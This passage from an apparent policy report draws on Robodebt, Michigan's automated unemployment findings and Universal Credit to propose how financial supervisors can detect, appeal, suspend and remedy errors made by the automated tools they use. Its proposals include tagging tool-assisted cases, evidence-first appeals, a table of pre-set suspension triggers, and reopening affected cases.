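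Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, after claimants sued. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of their right to due process. The state agreed that year to pay US$20 million, in addition to earlier refunds.

### How far this applies to firms with lawyers

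A large bank can spot and challenge a faulty calculation much more easily than a benefit claimant can. Justice Murphy stressed the gap in resources and information between the government and the people it pursued. A bank's lawyers would probably have challenged income averaging within weeks, and the bank could have paid for an appeal that produced a public ruling.

Small payments firms, sole traders and proposed bank directors are closer to the claimants' position. Even large banks may stay silent to protect their relationship with the supervisor. When a bank withdraws a candidate because the ECB seems likely to refuse, the case does not appear in any appeal statistics. The ECB's internal review board gave only a handful of opinions in 2025. Many ECB decisions give banks what they want, so a low number is not surprising, but the ECB can learn little from it about how often its staff or tools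 are wrong.

Supervisors also face a kind of error that these scandals did not involve, where a tool wrongly ranks a failing bank as safe. A wrongly accused bank may complain, but nobody is likely to complain about this error.

The surveys by Prenio and by Chiu and Prenio measure how widely financial authorities use AI. They do not record wrongful measures or missed failures, so they cannot show whether financial supervision has had a failure like these. The studies of food and workplace inspections compare ways of choosing targets, and do not show whether safety supervision has had one either.

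### Signals to watch

The authority first needs to know which cases involved a tool. Australia's government had not tagged Robodebt cases, so to count those that had reached the tribunal, staff had to open files and look for suspiciously steady fortnightly incomes. Nobody could count the internal reviews. A supervisor can avoid this by recording the tool and its version in the case file whenever one is used, even if it only wrote a summary.

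The authority can compare the share of appeals that succeed in cases with and without the tool. A few appeals can be enough to suggest a problem. If 20% of appeals normally succeed, the chance that at least five out of ten will succeed is about 3%. The authority should also count cases that it concedes or settles, because otherwise it could avoid losing appeals by giving in whenever a firm threatened one.

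Successful appeals cannot show how common an error is, because the firms that appeal are not typical. After an alarm, staff should recheck a random sample of cases that nobody challenged. If 10% of all cases contain the error, a sample of 50 has more than a 99% chance of including at least one.

Complaints are most useful when someone sorts them by cause. Three banks might complain about different measures, and only a person who read all three letters would notice that the tool had treated purchased loans as new lending each time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a system for bringing significant tribunal rulings to senior officials, and better ways for front-line staff to report concerns. Staff reports should also go to someone outside the team that runs the tool, since that team's budget or reputation may depend on it.

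When a tool clears firms or ranks them as low-risk, the authority should watch those firms for failures, frauds and whistleblower reports. Whenever one occurs, staff should look up the tool's assessment of the firm. They will still need random inspections, because a serious problem can remain hidden for years.

### Telling firms that AI was used

A firm is more likely to find an error if it knows that software contributed to the case. From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations covered by the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people, or does something closely related to making them. According to Carney, they need not explain how the program works. A general notice on a website would also do little to help a bank understand a particular letter.

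The letter could state what the tool was used for, list the facts taken from its output and explain how the firm can correct any errors. In the case of the bank that bought a portfolio of property loans, it might say, "Software analysed your quarterly returns and found that your property lending had grown by 40%." The bank could then reply that it had bought the loans, which it would not have been prompted to do by a statement that the authority "uses AI to support its work".

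Notice should not depend on whether the decision was fully automated. If it did, an authority could avoid giving notice by adding a nominal human role. Wilson and colleagues give the same warning about similar rules.

The Royal Commission wanted agencies to make their rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny, and Carney argues that transparency in welfare should have no exceptions. A supervisor has a better reason than a welfare agency to keep some details private, because a dishonest firm could adjust its returns to stay just below a published threshold. The supervisor can still give each firm the facts and reasons in its own case, and it should let auditors and courts examine the complete rules, because hiding the rules from them too would repeat one of Robodebt's worst features.

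### An appeal that starts from the evidence

During Robodebt, people had to complete two internal reviews before they could reach the tribunal. Another level of review achieves little if the new reviewer starts from the same output. In the property-loan case, a second official who read only the tool's summary would also see rapid growth and no mention of a purchase.

The person hearing the appeal should begin with the bank's objection and the original documents, and record a view before seeing the tool's summary or score. She must not have worked on the first decision. She needs the power to question the rule as well as its application, because checking the arithmetic would not have exposed the flaw in income averaging. If she finds a fault that could affect other firms, she should have to report it to the person who can suspend the tool.

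Australia has since given its new tribunal a similar duty. The tribunal's president must tell ministers or agencies about systemic problems, and an agency has three months to report on what it has done. Carney praises the speed of the tribunal's first referral, but notes that the council that received it declined to hold an inquiry.

People also need a decision they can appeal. Carney says Australian officials avoided or delayed making the formal decision that would have let people appeal to the tribunal. An informal warning that leads a bank to drop its candidate creates the same problem, so the candidate should be able to ask for a fresh review before the bank has to choose.

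The Royal Commission recommended that the government generally not pursue a debt while someone disputes it. Supervisors cannot always wait for a dispute to end, because a restriction may be protecting customers' money. The authority can keep an urgent measure in place but promise a first answer to the challenge within, say, ten working days. It can usually postpone collecting a fine until the appeal ends.

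### Deciding in advance when to stop

An authority that waits for a crisis before deciding when to suspend a tool will be under pressure to keep it running, because by then staff may have forgotten how to work without it and managers may have promised savings. Carney describes how the UK government refused to redesign Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, after adverse findings about how it treated irregular earnings. The government argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much.

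Australia's more recent record is better but uneven. In 2024, officials paused the recovery of certain debts fairly promptly after a tribunal ruled against the method behind them. In another scheme, automated cancellations of unemployment payments had not matched the legislation since April 2022, and Carney says officials paused them only very late.

The authority can write down its conditions when it first approves the tool. The numbers below are examples, which the authority should adjust to the number of cases and the harm an error would cause.

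| Event | What the authority does at once | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| A court or tribunal rejects a rule that the tool applies | Stops applying the rule to every firm and pauses measures that depend on it | Lawyers give final written advice that the corrected rule is lawful |
| Five of the last ten appeals succeed | Decides new cases without the tool and rechecks 50 past cases chosen at random | Staff have corrected the cause and a new test shows an acceptable error rate |
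| Three supervisors report the same kind of error within a month | Stops using the tool for that kind of case | The tool owner has found and corrected the cause |
| The law changes | Pauses the affected function before the change takes effect | A lawyer and a technician have checked the tool's rules against the new law |

A single tribunal member can be wrong, so if the authority disagrees with a ruling, it should appeal and seek an answer that applies to everyone. It should pause the rule in the meantime if continuing to apply it could do serious harm. It should also set a deadline for legal advice. After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended that officials either finalise draft advice within three months or record why they had decided not to.

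When an authority suspends a tool, it also has to suspend everything that depends on the tool's output. Switching off a risk score does not help a firm if last month's scores still determine who gets inspected, or if another program still sends letters based on them. The authority also needs a simple way to keep supervising without the tool. Supervisors could rank firms by complaints and late accounts for a few weeks. This would probably be less accurate, but it would make it easier to stop a faulty tool.

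### Reopening past cases

Once the authority has confirmed a fault, it should look for every case the fault could have affected. If its tool counted purchased loans as new lending, staff could search for every bank the tool had ever flagged for loan growth. They might find 40 banks, of which nine had bought loans, and four of those nine had received a restriction. The authority should review those four first and meanwhile suspend their restrictions, unless there is another good reason to keep them.

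The other five may also have suffered, perhaps through a lower risk rating or an unnecessary inspection. Staff should correct the records of all nine, tell any other authority that received the wrong information, and remove the false flags from data used to train later tools. The authority can refund a fine more easily than it can restore customers a business lost during a restriction, so it may also have to consider compensation where the law allows it.

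Other faults lead the authority to clear firms wrongly. If the tool overlooked a warning sign, the authority needs to reopen those firms' files on its own initiative, because none of them will ask for a review. It should start with the firms that hold the most customer money.

Where possible, the authority should find and correct cases itself instead of waiting for applications. Australia reduced the averaged debts to zero and refunded payments, but people seeking money from the latest compensation settlement had to register by May 2026. Anyone who had moved, lost trust in the government or misunderstood the notice could miss out. Registration makes more sense for losses that are not in the authority's records, such as the cost of a loan taken out to pay a false debt.

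An early settlement may also prove inadequate. The government distributed about A$112 million under the original Robodebt settlement in 2022. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that the people who later challenged that settlement relied on further evidence and no longer considered it fair. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a new settlement that adds A$475 million in compensation.

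According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the administrators expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, more than eight years after the robodebt scheme ended. A supervisor should therefore keep the records of a withdrawn tool for as long as someone might need them to prove a loss.
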